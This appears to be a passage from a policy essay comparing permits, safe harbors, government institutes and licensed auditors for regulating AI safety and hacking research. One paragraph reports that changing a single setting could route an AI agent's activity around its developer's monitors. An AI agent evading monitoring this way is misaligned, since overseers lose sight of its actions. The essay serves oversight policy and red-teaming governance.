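In the fourteenth month, a new administration takes office after promising to end hacking research at universities. The agency's new head can stop issuing new permits that day, but can't withdraw this one, because a change of policy isn't a listed ground for withdrawal. The team has ten months left, enough to finish the study. If the agency claims an emergency, it must produce evidence within three working days, and a court can examine it.

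The administration could still make the research difficult. It could cancel the team's federal grant, or cut the agency's staff so that nobody processed applications. Staff cuts would not stop this team from testing new models, because the team only has to give notice. A bigger danger is that officials could ask the developer not to provide its next model, as the White House did with Britain's AI Security Institute. The permit could not prevent that, so the team should have a contract with the developer that guarantees access to a frozen version for the whole study.

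### What other arrangements would do better

A permit requires a lot of paperwork for jailbreaking a chatbot through an ordinary account. A **statutory safe harbor** would suit this research better, because anyone who met its conditions could start immediately. It would also suit tests for bias or deception, where the main risks are a closed account or a legal threat. But under a safe harbor, nobody checks a researcher's precautions beforehand, which is a serious weakness if the experiment could harm strangers.

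**Testing inside a government institute** has clear advantages for the most hazardous work, because officials can use classified information about real weaknesses in power grids or weapons and can keep the results secret. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that the government must do the first independent checks on developers because no private market for such checks exists yet. But government testers may depend on companies for access, and ministers may prefer not to publish an awkward result. A small institute is also unlikely to try as many odd ideas as fifty university teams.

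**Licensed private auditors** would mainly examine developers. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation's staff could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* favours this approach because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Illinois already requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress outlined in November, would also bring in outside checks (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

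There is some evidence that outsiders find problems developers miss. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues describe how changing a single setting was enough to route an agent's activity around the monitors. One short test by one person can't show that annual audits would work across the industry, but it is a good reason to try more of them.

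The main doubt is whether auditors know how to do the job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that audits and severe-risk evaluations in one proposed federal framework rely on methods that don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues partly agree. They describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Auditors may also go easy on a developer that chooses and pays them, so Brundage and colleagues want rules on financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

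The FRONTIER Act would let a private verification organisation subcontract specialised work, so the university team might run its hacking tests for an auditor that already had access to the model. The team would then have to negotiate its right to publish.

The remaining option is **no special regime**. Much safety research is already lawful, and a permit scheme could make it harder if universities and developers demanded permits for work that doesn't need them. Someone who uses their own computers to train a small model to deceive should not need permission. A developer's hacking tests on a powerful model are also lawful, but they are dangerous enough to need compulsory precautions.

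The table matches each kind of research to the arrangement that seems to suit it best.

| Research | Best arrangement | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking, or testing for bias or deception, through an ordinary account | Statutory safe harbor | Low danger to outsiders, and many researchers |
| Hacking tests by an independent team on its own servers | Permit | Someone should check the containment first |
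| Tests that may produce illegal images | Permit for named testers | An open exemption would attract offenders |
| Checking a developer's internal monitoring and security | Licensed auditor | The work needs continuing access to company records |
| Tests involving classified weaknesses or detailed weapons knowledge | Government institute | The results may be too dangerous to share |
| Training small models to study deception | No special regime | The work is already lawful and poses little danger |
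| A developer's hacking tests on its own frontier model | Compulsory safety rules, with outside auditors | The developer has no need of an exemption |

Some projects will move from one row to another. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot under a safe harbor may obtain attack code that looks like it would work and want to test it. The safe harbor should cover reporting the code to the developer, but the researcher should need a permit before running it with an AI agent that could spread the attack.
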